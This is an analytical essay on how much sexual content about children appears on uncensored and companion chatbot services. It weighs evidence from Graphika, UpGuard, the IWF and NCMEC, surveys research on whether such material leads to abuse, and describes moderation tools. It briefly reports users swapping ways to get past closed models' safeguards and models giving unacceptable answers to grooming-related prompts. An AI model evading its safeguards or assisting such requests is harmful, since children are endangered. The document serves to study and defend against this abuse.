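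Privacy is a good reason to run a model at home, where nobody else can see the conversation. That privacy equally protects people writing about lawful fantasies and people writing about abusing a child, so home use is very hard to police. Customers of a commercial service have much less privacy to lose. An operator who already reads chats to learn what keeps customers attached has little basis for objecting that an automatic filter would invade their privacy.

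Users also complain about needless refusals. A crude filter might block a parent who asks about the signs of abuse, or a romance between adults who mention their schooldays. Such mistakes justify building a more accurate filter and letting users appeal, but they don't justify a service that writes sexual content about children on request.

Researchers also have reasons to want models that do not refuse. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that police may use modified models to simulate possible attacks. Child-protection analysts could need a model that will read and sort abusive conversations. This work requires controlled access for a few people, and a public role-play site does not help with it.

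The developer of a tool for removing refusals told NPR that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever". His concern is reasonable when a few companies decide which political or medical questions a chatbot will answer. It has little bearing on abuse images, because legislatures made those illegal long before chatbots existed. It applies somewhat more to text-only material, because the law differs between countries and companies often have to decide for themselves what to allow.

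## How much sexual content about children has been found in them?

Investigators have found more than 10,000 chatbot characters presented as sexualised children, a handful of leaked role-play scenarios about child abuse, and a chatbot site that displayed AI-generated CSAM. These findings can't be added together because each came from a different kind of search. Child-protection bodies publish much larger totals, but those cover all kinds of AI-generated material, and only a small part of it has a recorded link to chatbots.

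### Characters presented as children

The largest number comes from *Character Flaws* (2025) by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Graphika searched five of the most visited platforms that host user-made characters for terms that creators use to label their work, and counted the characters active on 31 January 2025. On one platform, where people share character descriptions that others can download, it found 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 labelled as underage and available for sexual scenarios. On the other four platforms combined, it found just over 100.

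About 99% of the total therefore comes from a single site. Perhaps that site allows what the others remove. The search method may also explain some of the gap, since openly labelled characters are easy to count and creators have a reason to hide them on sites where moderators delete them. Graphika found creators obscuring characters' ages and using alternative spellings to avoid moderators, and a keyword search would miss many of those characters. But one character can carry several labels, so the figures of 7,140 and 4,000 may overlap.

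Graphika's analysts did not chat with any of these characters, so they counted what creators advertised, not what a model wrote in reply. Graphika says that platforms host tens or even hundreds of thousands of user-made characters, but it gives no total for the site with the 7,140, so readers can't calculate what share of that site's characters sexualise children. The number is large compared with Graphika's other findings, since no platform had more than 50 characters that promoted hatred or violent extremism.

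Some of the characters had a big audience. The examples Graphika reproduced had counters showing from about 20,000 to 4.5 million chats. Graphika selected these examples and does not explain what the platforms count as a chat, so the counters are a poor guide to the typical character.

Not all of the 10,000 characters Graphika counted depend on uncensored open-weight models. Some creators advertised that their characters worked with closed models from large developers, while others recommended open-weight ones. A user can load the same character into either kind of model. A creator's advertisement is weak evidence that a closed model actually produced the content, but Graphika also found users exchanging ways to get past closed models' safeguards. Its figure is best read as a count of demand and supply among people who write characters, regardless of which model is used.

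Users disagree about whether sexualised child characters are acceptable. Graphika found that some members of adult role-play communities on Reddit thought such characters went too far. Contributors to an anonymous message board with a long history of discussing them showed little concern.

### Prompts leaking from badly configured servers

UpGuard, a security company, found more direct evidence of what people do with these systems. According to WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025), its researchers were scanning the web for configuration mistakes in March 2025 when they found about 400 exposed AI systems. All of them used the same free program for running open-weight models, and 117 were leaking users' prompts. Most of these 117 systems looked like tests, and others contained harmless material such as quizzes. Three were running role-play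 with ready-made characters, and two of those three were overtly sexual.

UpGuard collected new data every minute for 24 hours, gathering 952 messages that contained 108 role-play scenarios. Five of the scenarios (4.6%) involved children, some as young as seven. This is the closest thing to a measured rate of such role-play on open-weight models.

Five scenarios about children out of 108 is still far from a reliable rate. The scenarios seem to have come from only three servers, which leaked because they were misconfigured, and there is no reason to think that their users were typical. Even if the 108 scenarios had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 2% to 10%. WIRED also doesn't report how many of the 952 messages belonged to the five scenarios, so they could have made up most of the day's traffic or hardly any of it.

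UpGuard could not identify the operators, but Greg Pollock, its director of research, thought they were probably small and possibly individuals. The data contained no usernames. Pollock saw signs that people had uploaded some of the same characters or scenarios to several companion sites, but could not connect the leak to any of them. The finding is therefore better evidence about hobbyists than about commercial services.

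Pollock told WIRED that people are using language models to "mass-produce" fantasies of child sexual abuse. Five scenarios in one day show that some people use open-weight models for this purpose, but not that they do so on that scale. Later summaries have overstated the finding. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1020*, a public record of the case, refers to "hundreds" of role-play scenarios and to CSAM, but WIRED reported 108 scenarios and described only text.

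### Abuse images on a chatbot site

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) looks for images because its legal remit covers visual material. *'Disturbing' AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) describes its first case involving chatbots. After a member of the public reported a chatbot site, IWF analysts visited it and found mostly cartoon-style pictures and nothing they could act on. They later followed a link from a popular social media platform to the same web address and found photorealistic abuse images. The analysts believe the site has two versions and shows one or the other depending on how a visitor arrives. An inspector who typed in the address might therefore not see the abuse images.

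Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, the IWF recorded 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM from this site. It placed 16 of them in Category C, the least severe of the three categories in UK law, which covers sexual posing and nudity. In 14 of the reports, the children appeared to be mainly aged 11 to 13, and one report showed a child between 7 and 10. The images were less extreme than much of the AI-generated material the IWF sees elsewhere. It placed 65% of the AI-generated videos it identified in 2025 in Category A, the most severe.

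The image files still contained the prompts used to make them, and analysts concluded that whoever wrote the prompts clearly intended to create abuse images. They could not tell whether that person worked for the site, since both its owners and its users create the chatbots. The site also offered to generate more images of the same kind. Analysts had no legal power to try this, so it remains unclear whether the site's own software made the pictures. The IWF also did not identify the language model behind the chats, so it cannot be determined from this case whether that model was uncensored.

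The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) later found chatbot pages on the open web that displayed illegal images of real children who were confirmed victims of abuse. The IWF does not say how many pages or victims it found, or whether someone had made the images with AI or posted old ones.

### How the IWF's totals have changed

In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise over 2024. Its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a much larger rise for the same year because it counts reports instead of files, and each report can contain many files. In the table below, the 2024 figures for all files and for still images are approximate because they are calculated from the IWF's percentages.

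| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | about −35% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

Video accounts for all of the increase in files, while the number of still images apparently fell by about a third. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the IWF suggests that offenders may have moved from still images to video as open video models became widely available, though it does not record this systematically. It also acknowledges that its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, so a change in search strategy could look like a change in offending.

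Chatbot sites account for a small part of what the IWF finds. If all 17 reports from the chatbot site counted as realistic, they made up about 3.5% of the year's 491 reports. The true share is a little higher, because the IWF later found more chatbot pages. But the IWF's remit excludes text role-play, so these figures would not change even if a service wrote thousands of abusive stories a day.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Most of the children appeared to be between 7 and 13, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026), and the IWF's announcement (2026) also mentions children under two.

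The 40% comparison appears to cover only still images, since 4,512 is close to the 4,586 in the table and far below the total that includes videos. Its baseline is also a low year. The 6,310 images in six months are fewer than the roughly 7,030 in all of 2024, although at that pace the 2026 total would be well above those of both earlier years. None of these accounts gives the number of images that came from chatbot services.

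### Why 1.5 million reports do not mean 1.5 million AI images

NCMEC's CyberTipline received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports were not reports of AI-generated CSAM, although news stories have often treated the figures that way.

The misunderstanding began with the figures for the first half of 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) said that AI-related reports had "soared" to 440,419, from 6,835 in the same period a year earlier. The New York Times had published a figure of 485,000, of which 380,000 came from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

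In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports were apparent matches to known abuse images, found by hash matching the data Amazon used to train its AI models. None concerned AI-generated material. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how this went unnoticed for half a year. The CyberTipline form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick when a user generates an abuse image, but also when someone types a request for one, uploads an old image to a chatbot, or finds an old image in training data.

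Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved CSAM. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had set its matching loosely to avoid missing anything, which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn, who had studied AI-generated CSAM at Stanford, that it had learned of this only a week earlier, and that Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor their fingerprints. Pfefferkorn blames Amazon for sending reports that nobody could use, and NCMEC for an ambiguous form and for letting the public misread the total.

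Bloomberg's finding covered the first six months. For the full year, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon's scans of training data. NCMEC broke down the rest, first in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) and later on its page *Generative AI (GAI)*. The table uses the later figures, which are all minimums.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports |
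|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users who applied AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
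| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 200,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain. NCMEC's page still listed 1.5 million in May 2026, but by August the figure was "more than 400,000". NCMEC also raised its estimate of the unexplained reports from 133,000 in March to more than 200,000, so the categories now add up to roughly the published total.

NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-generated CSAM, the sum of the three rows about users. About 80% of these are in the row for AI applied to a CSAM file without a text prompt. NCMEC has described that group both as people who "alter or manipulate" such files and as people who "engage or alter" them. It is hard to know how many of these attempts produced a new image. Only the 7,000 reports in the table's third row definitely concern people who had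 made or kept one.

Chatbot conversations appear in only one category, the 3,000 reports of other uses, which make up less than 1% of the 400,000 reports. Not all of those 3,000 involve chats, and NCMEC does not separate role-play with a fictional child from the use of AI to groom a real one. Some of the 200,000 unexplained reports might also concern chatbots.

Excluding Amazon's reports from the later total reduces the rise since 2024 from about twenty-two times to six times. This may understate the rise, because Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were among that year's 67,000, the comparable figure for 2024 would be about 36,000 and the increase would be elevenfold. Growth in reports is not a direct measure of growth in offending. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), notes that OpenAI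 sent roughly 80 times as many reports during one period of 2025 as in the same period of 2024. More abuse, more customers or better detection could explain such a jump.

The CyberTipline also misses a lot. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. NAAG points out that companies cannot report what people generate at home. A commercial service that never looks at what its chatbot writes also has nothing to report. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total. Character.AI's owner, one of the few companion businesses that NCMEC names, filed at least 100 reports, but more than half lacked enough information to show where the offence took place.

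NCMEC had not added a 2026 total to its page by August, but it said that Amazon's reports became more useful early in the year. If Amazon also stops sending false positives, the next annual total could fall steeply even while the abuse increases.

### What Bloomberg's count of open models covers

In October 2026 Bloomberg published a feature on how open models contribute to the spread of CSAM, which Tangermann (2026) summarises for Futurism in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*. Rebecca Portnoff, a specialist in AI and child safety, told Bloomberg that offenders were using more than 500 open-source models for CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. Bloomberg also described dark-web communities with up to hundreds of thousands of members.

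This evidence concerns image generation, not chatbots. The feature, as Tangermann describes it, is about offenders who train models on existing abuse images and use them to make new ones. These image models cannot hold a conversation, and role-play services built on uncensored language models can produce images only if the operator adds an image model. The 500 models should therefore not be treated as a subset of the 11,598 uncensored language models that Lin and colleagues listed.

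The number also depends on what counts as a model. Many offenders use small add-on files that adjust an existing image model, for example to reproduce one child's likeness. The IWF found 202 models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025, some trained to depict identified victims. Tangermann does not say whether Portnoff's figure includes add-ons. Tangermann's article also repeats the claim that the 1.5 million CyberTipline reports were "instances of AI-generated CSAM", although Bloomberg had reported in January that none of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material.

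Companion apps that draw their characters on request combine text and image models. The IWF regards this combination as a growing risk, but neither its figures nor Bloomberg's show how many apps offer it or how often people use it to make CSAM.

### The missing figure

No study has measured what share of conversations on uncensored services sexualise children. Graphika counted characters without knowing how people used them. Lin and colleagues found that 29 of 37 services had character prompts that users could use for sexual role-play about children, but this count does not show whether anyone did. UpGuard saw real prompts, but from a few servers whose owners it could not identify. Multiplying any of these numbers by an estimate of the market's size would give an answer that looks precise but has almost no evidence to support it.

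Measuring the share of conversations with sexual content about children would require a random sample from several services and a fixed definition of such content, including whether it covers characters who are said to be 18 but behave like children. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a share when a chatbot's output is public. NAAG cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. About 23,000 of them, or under 1%, depicted children. Role-play chats are private, so only the operators could supply a similar sample, and nobody could supply one for models that people run at home.

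A share of conversations would also be a poor guide to the number of people involved. A few customers who spend hours a day on such role-play could account for most of it, or many might each have tried it once.

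## What harm does the material do if no real child is shown?

Even an exact count of abusive conversations would not show how much harm they do. People who defend synthetic material argue that an invented child cannot be harmed. Child-protection bodies reply that much of it involves real children, and that even wholly invented material may encourage people to abuse children.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues give the fullest child-protection argument. They list seven harms, all involving images and video, and mention chatbots only once, as a way of making material more emotionally engaging. Their paper reviews other people's evidence, which is much stronger for some of the harms than for others.

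| Harm claimed for AI-generated CSAM | Main evidence | Does it extend to text about an invented child? |
|---|---|---|
| It depicts real children, including known victims | Images found by analysts; research on victims | No |
| People use it to groom or extort children | Case reports; an analysis of extortion reports | Only if someone sends the text to a child |
| It makes abuse seem normal | Studies of people who viewed CSAM; theory | Possibly |
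| It draws people into offending | Studies of people who viewed CSAM; offenders' comments; theory | Possibly |
| Teenagers use it against classmates | Surveys of teenagers | No |
| It takes up investigators' time | Accounts from police and child-protection bodies | Rarely |
| It creates a market for abuse | Recorded sales and prosecutions; theory about demand | Possibly |

Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that their case rests on "well-established mechanisms" rather than speculation about the future. This is fair for the harms to children who appear in images, but too strong for the claims that the material makes abuse seem normal and draws people into offending, since they acknowledge that there is little evidence directly linking harm-minimising beliefs to offending.

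### Real children in synthetic images

Some image generators were trained partly on images of real abuse. In 2023 a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to CSAM in a widely used training dataset of five billion captioned images. The dataset's owners later removed the links, but early versions of a popular image generator had already been trained on the dataset.

Not every synthetic image has this history. A model that has learned separately what children and adult pornography look like may be able to combine the two. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that synthetic material is built on datasets containing CSAM "and/or images of real children". Almost any large collection of photographs would fit the second part of that description. Using someone's holiday photos without permission is wrong, but much less so than using a record of a child's rape.

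The evidence of harm is clearest when offenders adapt a model to depict a particular victim. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser photographed his abuse of her when she was between three and eight years old. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on those pictures and shared the models for free. IWF analysts say they can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened.

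Another survivor feared that people would alter her pictures to suggest that she had enjoyed the abuse. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly feared being recognised, and 30% said they had already been recognised. The survey predates modern image generators, so it does not measure any harm that synthetic images add. But it shows that images can go on harming someone long after the abuse has ended, and a new image of the same person's face could plausibly do the same.

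Offenders also make sexual images of children who had not been abused before. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and Interpol in 11 countries estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year, as many as 1 in 25 children in some countries. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a far higher figure among 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 36.3% said that someone had made a sexualised AI image of them without their consent.

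The gap is too large to be explained by chance, because the margin of error for a sample of 557 is only about four percentage points. The studies covered different countries, and their questions may have differed too. Steel also found that 55.3% of the teenagers had made an image with a "nudification" tool, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite American research in which only a small number had made such pictures of their peers. Steel's figures therefore need confirmation from another survey. Even the lower estimate of 1 in 25 would mean about one child in a typical classroom.

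This evidence applies to chatbot services mainly when they also generate images, particularly from uploaded photographs. A language model can write about an invented child without using anyone's picture, so the argument about victims' images hardly applies to text-only role-play. However, a user could base a character on a real child, such as a pupil or neighbour, and publishing that character would expose the child to humiliation even without a picture.

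### Grooming, extortion and investigators' time

Some offenders threaten to publish a fabricated sexual image of a child unless the child sends money or real pictures. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis by NCMEC and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which found that fabricated imagery featured in 11% of financial extortion reports where the offender's tactics could be identified. The imagery may not have been made with AI, but the harm to the child does not depend on how it was made. Research on sexual extortion in general links it to anxiety, self-harm and, in some cases, suicide.

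Language models could also help people groom children by writing messages that win a child's trust. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 500 prompts about risks to children, including requests for help with manipulation and impersonation. The models gave unacceptable answers to between 2% and 58% of the prompts. Uncensored models might well do worse. The test did not measure how often offenders make such requests or whether the messages work on children.

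Realistic images can also delay the rescue of real children, because investigators have to determine whether the child in a picture exists. The IWF compares this to looking for a needle in a haystack. Neither the IWF nor Ó Ciardha and colleagues estimate how many hours police lose or how many children they reach late. AI-generated images are still a fairly small share of what the IWF handles, so the effect may be modest for now, but it would grow as the images become more numerous and realistic.

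A defendant could also claim that a genuine recording of abuse is synthetic. The IWF says such arguments have been limited so far. Text about an invented child usually creates neither problem, although police who find a chat log might have to work out whether its author was describing a fantasy or a real child.

### Does the material lead people to abuse children?

According to the escalation hypothesis, sexual material about children strengthens a user's sexual interest in them, makes abuse seem acceptable, or leads the user to search for something more extreme. Ó Ciardha and colleagues support this hypothesis with psychologist Michael Seto's motivation-facilitation model, in which people offend when they have a motive, such as sexual interest in children, and something makes acting on it easier, such as alcohol or access to a child. Synthetic material might make offending easier by weakening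 a person's inhibitions.

They also worry that people who would avoid ordinary CSAM may see synthetic material as safe. A British survey found that 40% of adults either believed AI-generated CSAM was legal or were unsure. This makes the concern plausible, but the survey did not measure whether the belief had led anyone to look for the material.

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of people who searched for CSAM on the dark web. *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online* (Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, 2022) analysed anonymous answers from 1,546 people who said they used such material. Of these, 42% had sought direct contact with children online after viewing it, and 58% had at some point feared that viewing it might lead to sexual acts against a child or another person. The share who had sought contact rose with how often they viewed CSAM, from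 23% of occasional users to 61% of daily users.

This result does not show that viewing caused the contact. Someone with a strong sexual interest in children might do both more often. The survey also found that 60% of those who had told someone close to them about their use had sought contact with children, compared with 24% of those who had told nobody, yet confiding in someone is unlikely to have caused the contact. The sample was also highly self-selected, since fewer than 2% of the 108,330 people who opened the survey ended up in the analysis. The IWF nevertheless cites the survey, which did not measure desensitisation, as demonstrating "a clear link" between CSAM, desensitisation and lower inhibition.

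Endrass, Urbaniok and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (2009). They followed 231 Swiss men whom police had identified as CSAM users in 2002. Over the next six years, the authorities investigated, charged or convicted two of them (0.8%) for sexually abusing a child. The researchers concluded that viewing CSAM alone is not a risk factor for contact offending, at least among men with no history of it.

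Their conclusion is also too strong. With only two cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%, and the study did not measure how often similar men who did not view CSAM came under investigation. Police had caught every man in the study, which may have deterred some of them. Official records also miss most hidden abuse. *Legal revision of “child pornography” (§184b German Criminal Code)* describes a meta-analysis of 21 studies covering 4,464 online offenders. About one in eight had a known contact offence, but in the studies that asked the offenders, 55% admitted to one. Some of them may have abused a child before they viewed CSAM, so even the higher figure does not show that viewing it leads to contact abuse.

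Newer research has not resolved this. *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences* (Baskurt, O’Donaghy and Babchishin, 2026) compared 238 men known only for image offences with 94 who had also committed contact offences, and combined the results with earlier studies. The men with contact offences had longer criminal records (by 0.44 standard deviations) and identified more with children emotionally (by 0.28), both modest differences. This fits the view that traits other than viewing CSAM help determine who goes on to abuse a child, but the study did not test whether viewing adds to the risk.

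D'Urso and Giuliani (2026), in *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, reviewed 29 studies of online and contact offenders. They could not combine the reoffending results from the three treatment groups they found because each study measured something different. Most of the research on offenders' backgrounds looked at people at a single point in time or asked them to recall the past, so it cannot show what led to what.

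Research on how pornography use escalates has a similar weakness. De Roos and Willkomm (2026) surveyed 228 young men for *Crossing the Line* and gave them higher "escalation" scores if they often watched a type of pornography that did not arouse them much. These men may have become desensitised to it, or, as de Roos and Willkomm acknowledge, they may have been curious about it. A single survey also cannot measure change over time.

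All of this research concerns ordinary pornography or images of real abuse. There is even less evidence on fictional images. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of newspaper reports, describes a prosecutor and the director of a survivors' centre who believed that such images lead to abuse, and an offender who feared his collection might lead him to commit worse offences. The offender's account deserves some weight, but a few press reports cannot show how common his experience is.

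### Could fiction be a substitute for abuse?

The substitution hypothesis holds that some people who are attracted to children will use fictional material instead of abusing a child or viewing real CSAM. Ó Ciardha and colleagues attribute an early version to the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri. In 2018, before modern image generators, Moen and Sterri suggested that material involving no real child may not be inherently harmful and that access to it might prevent some abuse.

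Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) also apply Seto's model in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, but show that it can support either hypothesis. Fictional material might increase arousal and encourage beliefs that excuse abuse. It might also provide release and spare people from suppressing their feelings, and some studies link such suppression to a greater self-perceived risk of offending. Settling the dispute therefore requires data, and Lievesley and colleagues emphasise how little there is.

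The most direct evidence concerns owners of child-like sex dolls. Harper and Lievesley (2022) wrote in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* that nothing was known about these people when the study began. They found that owners expressed less inclination to abuse a child, and were less preoccupied with sex, than people who were attracted to children but had no doll. The review *Child-like sex dolls* describes another survey, in which owners attracted to children reported less compulsive sexual behaviour since they began using a doll.

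These results count against the escalation hypothesis, but they are weak evidence of substitution. People who buy a doll may already have been less inclined to abuse a child. Owners also have a reason to describe their dolls as beneficial when legislatures are considering bans. Neither survey tracked whether participants later offended. Lievesley and Harper worked on both the first doll study and the 2023 review that cites it, so the two are not independent.

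Studies of whole populations offer weak evidence in the same direction. Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention research from the Czech Republic suggesting that sexual offences, including child abuse, fell when pornography, including CSAM, became easier to obtain. They object that this was a natural experiment without controls. The objection is reasonable, since many other changes in a country can affect its crime rate.

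People who are attracted to children and try not to offend disagree about what helps them. In one study that Lievesley and colleagues cite, some avoided masturbation to manage their risk, while in another, some used fantasy to avoid turning to CSAM. Both groups might be right about themselves, in which case fictional material could increase the danger from some people and reduce it from others, and an average would hide both effects. Lievesley and colleagues report that nobody has tested fictional material as part of treatment. The treatment studies that D'Urso and Giuliani reviewed were small and had no control groups, and many participants dropped out.

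Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the comparison between synthetic CSAM and controlled drugs supplied to addicts, because a clinic measures the dose and supervises the patient, while people use synthetic CSAM alone and in unlimited amounts. They call the claim that it is harmless "extraordinary" and demand equally extraordinary evidence. The escalation hypothesis also lacks good evidence for fictional material, so the burden of proof is not so one-sided, but their point about supervision is strong. They accept that some carefully controlled material might help certain people avoid offending, provided it neither depicts real children nor is built from images of them. Proof of substitution would therefore justify trials in a clinic, but not an anonymous role-play site that makes money by keeping its customers talking.

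### What carries over to interactive text?

None of the studies described above tested role-play with a chatbot. The Finnish and Swiss studies looked at people who had viewed images of real abuse, and the doll studies concerned physical objects. Written stories may be closer to chatbot role-play, but Lievesley and colleagues cite no measured effect of such stories on offending. They report only a concern, based on social learning theory, that the stories encourage fantasies about abuse and make it seem normal.

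Interactive text could be more harmful than a story because the user decides what happens next and the chatbot adapts to what the user likes. A character might also appear to welcome the abuse, which could reinforce the belief that children want sex with adults. Lievesley and colleagues argue that researchers should consider not only what people fantasise about but also how often, how long and how intensely they do so. A chatbot could increase all three because, unlike a story, it can continue for as long as the user wants.

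They also cite research suggesting that people are more likely to act on a fantasy if it seems feasible. Role-play that rehearses how to get a child alone might therefore be more dangerous than an impossible scene set in another world. This is an inference from research on fantasy in general, and none of these studies tested it with chatbots.

Interactivity might also make a chatbot a more effective substitute, since it could satisfy people who would otherwise look for images of real children or for a child to talk to. The same features support both predictions, so how absorbing a chatbot is does not show which effect is larger.

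A convincing study would have to follow many users for years and compare them with similar people who did not use such services. If 0.8% of one group came to police attention for contact abuse, as in the Swiss study, researchers would need about 5,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rate half as high in the other. They could study fewer people if they measured something more common, such as attempts to contact children online, but they would then depend on participants' honesty.

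### When the user is a child

A real child may be the one having a sexual conversation with a chatbot, even if every character is an invented adult. The conversation could teach a 13-year-old that sexual talk with adults is normal, even without the plan to meet the child that many human groomers have. According to research cited by Krishna-Kumar and colleagues, children are also less able to recognise manipulation and more inclined to trust a machine that behaves sociably.

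Their benchmark covers grooming, emotional dependence and romantic attachment, but it excludes sexual content about minors. Because it tests models rather than children, it shows that some chatbots respond badly to vulnerable users but not how much harm results. None of the research described here followed children who had sexual conversations with chatbots.

In the survey by Insoll and colleagues, about 64% of respondents had first seen CSAM or other illegal violent material before they turned 18. The survey had no comparison group, so this does not show that early exposure leads to later use. Respondents who first saw the material after the age of 35 had the highest rate of contacting children (59%), although the researchers had expected higher rates among those who saw it young.

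A more certain harm to child users comes from chatbots that accept photographs. If a 14-year-old sends one a sexual picture of themselves, a stranger's server then holds an image of a real child, which someone could copy or use for blackmail.

### Is it wrong even if it leads to no abuse?

Moen and Sterri's two suggestions are independent. Fictional material might wrong nobody and still lead some people to abuse children, or it might reduce abuse overall and still wrong the child whose face it shows. Evidence about offending can therefore resolve only part of the moral question.

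A sexual image of an identifiable child wrongs that child whether or not it changes the viewer's behaviour. It takes away the child's control over something very intimate, and a survivor may experience it as a continuation of the abuse. The same reasoning applies to a published sexual story about a real pupil. It would hold even if someone proved that such images reduced contact offending, because preventing harm to some children does not entitle anyone to use another child's likeness in this way.

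A victim is much harder to identify when an adult privately writes about a wholly invented child and the model has not drawn on anyone's abuse. One can object that the role-play treats children as sexual objects and so expresses contempt for children in general. A defender can answer that private fantasies are not acts. Ó Ciardha and colleagues do not resolve this disagreement, because their argument concerns images and relies mainly on harm to real people. US courts face a related question when they decide whether the Constitution protects sexual material about fictional children.

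## How can a service detect sexual content about children?

A service can use software to check characters for sexual content about children before publishing them, messages before the model reads them, replies before the user sees them, and pictures before storing or displaying them. People can then review what the software flags and report it where necessary.

Many companion services leave out some of these checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four of them to describe their safeguards between July and September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, two of the services did not check prompts and replies across all the models they used, and a third did not check replies across all of its models. Two services had no moderators or safety staff. The companies supplied this information themselves and had no reason to understate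 their safeguards.

User reports are a poor replacement for these checks, because in a private chat the only user who could report the abuse is the one taking part in it. Character.AI confirmed 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation in those three months, while the other three services confirmed 47, 8 and 2. All 47 were about drawings and came from organisations or people with recognised expertise. Character.AI is much bigger than the others, which explains some of the gap.

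### Checking characters before publication

A character's description takes the least work to check, because it is short and one check protects everyone who might later chat with the character. The service should also check the name, opening message and portrait, and repeat the check whenever the creator changes anything.

Many services would start with a list of keywords. Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources* (2020) offers approved services a list of more than 37,000 terms in several languages, for use in search, messaging and prompts. Matching words against a list is fast and costs almost nothing, but it can't detect a child described in ordinary words, and it may flag a character who teaches at a primary school. It works better for selecting descriptions to check more closely than for rejecting them automatically.

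OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, also recommends linking every upload to a user. If a service removes a character for sexualising children, it can then check what else the same user has published.

### Checking messages and replies

A conventional text classifier gives each message a score for each type of harm, and the operator sets the score at which the service acts. OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers can call from their own apps, has a category for sexual content involving people under 18. That category covers only text, and OpenAI warns that the API does not replace dedicated CSAM detection.

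A safeguard model is a language model trained to classify text rather than converse. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes several that sort content into fixed categories. One labels each message safe, unsafe or controversial and identifies the type of harm. For chatbot replies, it also records whether the chatbot refused, which an operator could use to measure how often its model complies with requests it should decline.

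A safeguard model can check a chatbot's reply after it is complete or while the chatbot is producing it. A complete reply gives the model more evidence, but the user must either wait for the check or see the text before the check is finished. If the model instead checks each word or part of a word as it is produced, taking into account everything written so far, the service can stop a reply partway through, but the decision is based on less evidence.

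A service needs to check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. A user may only ask the character to continue, and the abusive text then appears in the reply. The user's messages give more evidence of what the user wanted. According to eSafety, Character.AI suspended or banned users when it detected new abuse material in its chatbot's output, but not when it detected references to such material in users' prompts.

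OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a rule written by the operator instead of fixed categories. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained the internal tool behind it on labelling tasks, rewarding consistent judgements and teaching it to explain them. A small operator can use the explanations to see why the model flagged something and which part of the rule needs rewording.

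In 2026, the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, held an event at OpenAI's headquarters where engineers tried OpenAI's method of using a fast classifier to select what gpt-oss-safeguard reads. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) reports that eleven companies took part in this work and that some hoped to use the tools. Although the account is promotional, it acknowledges that the tools still need work to interpret interleaved context. They are likely to have this problem with long role-play, where the important details are scattered among hundreds of other messages.

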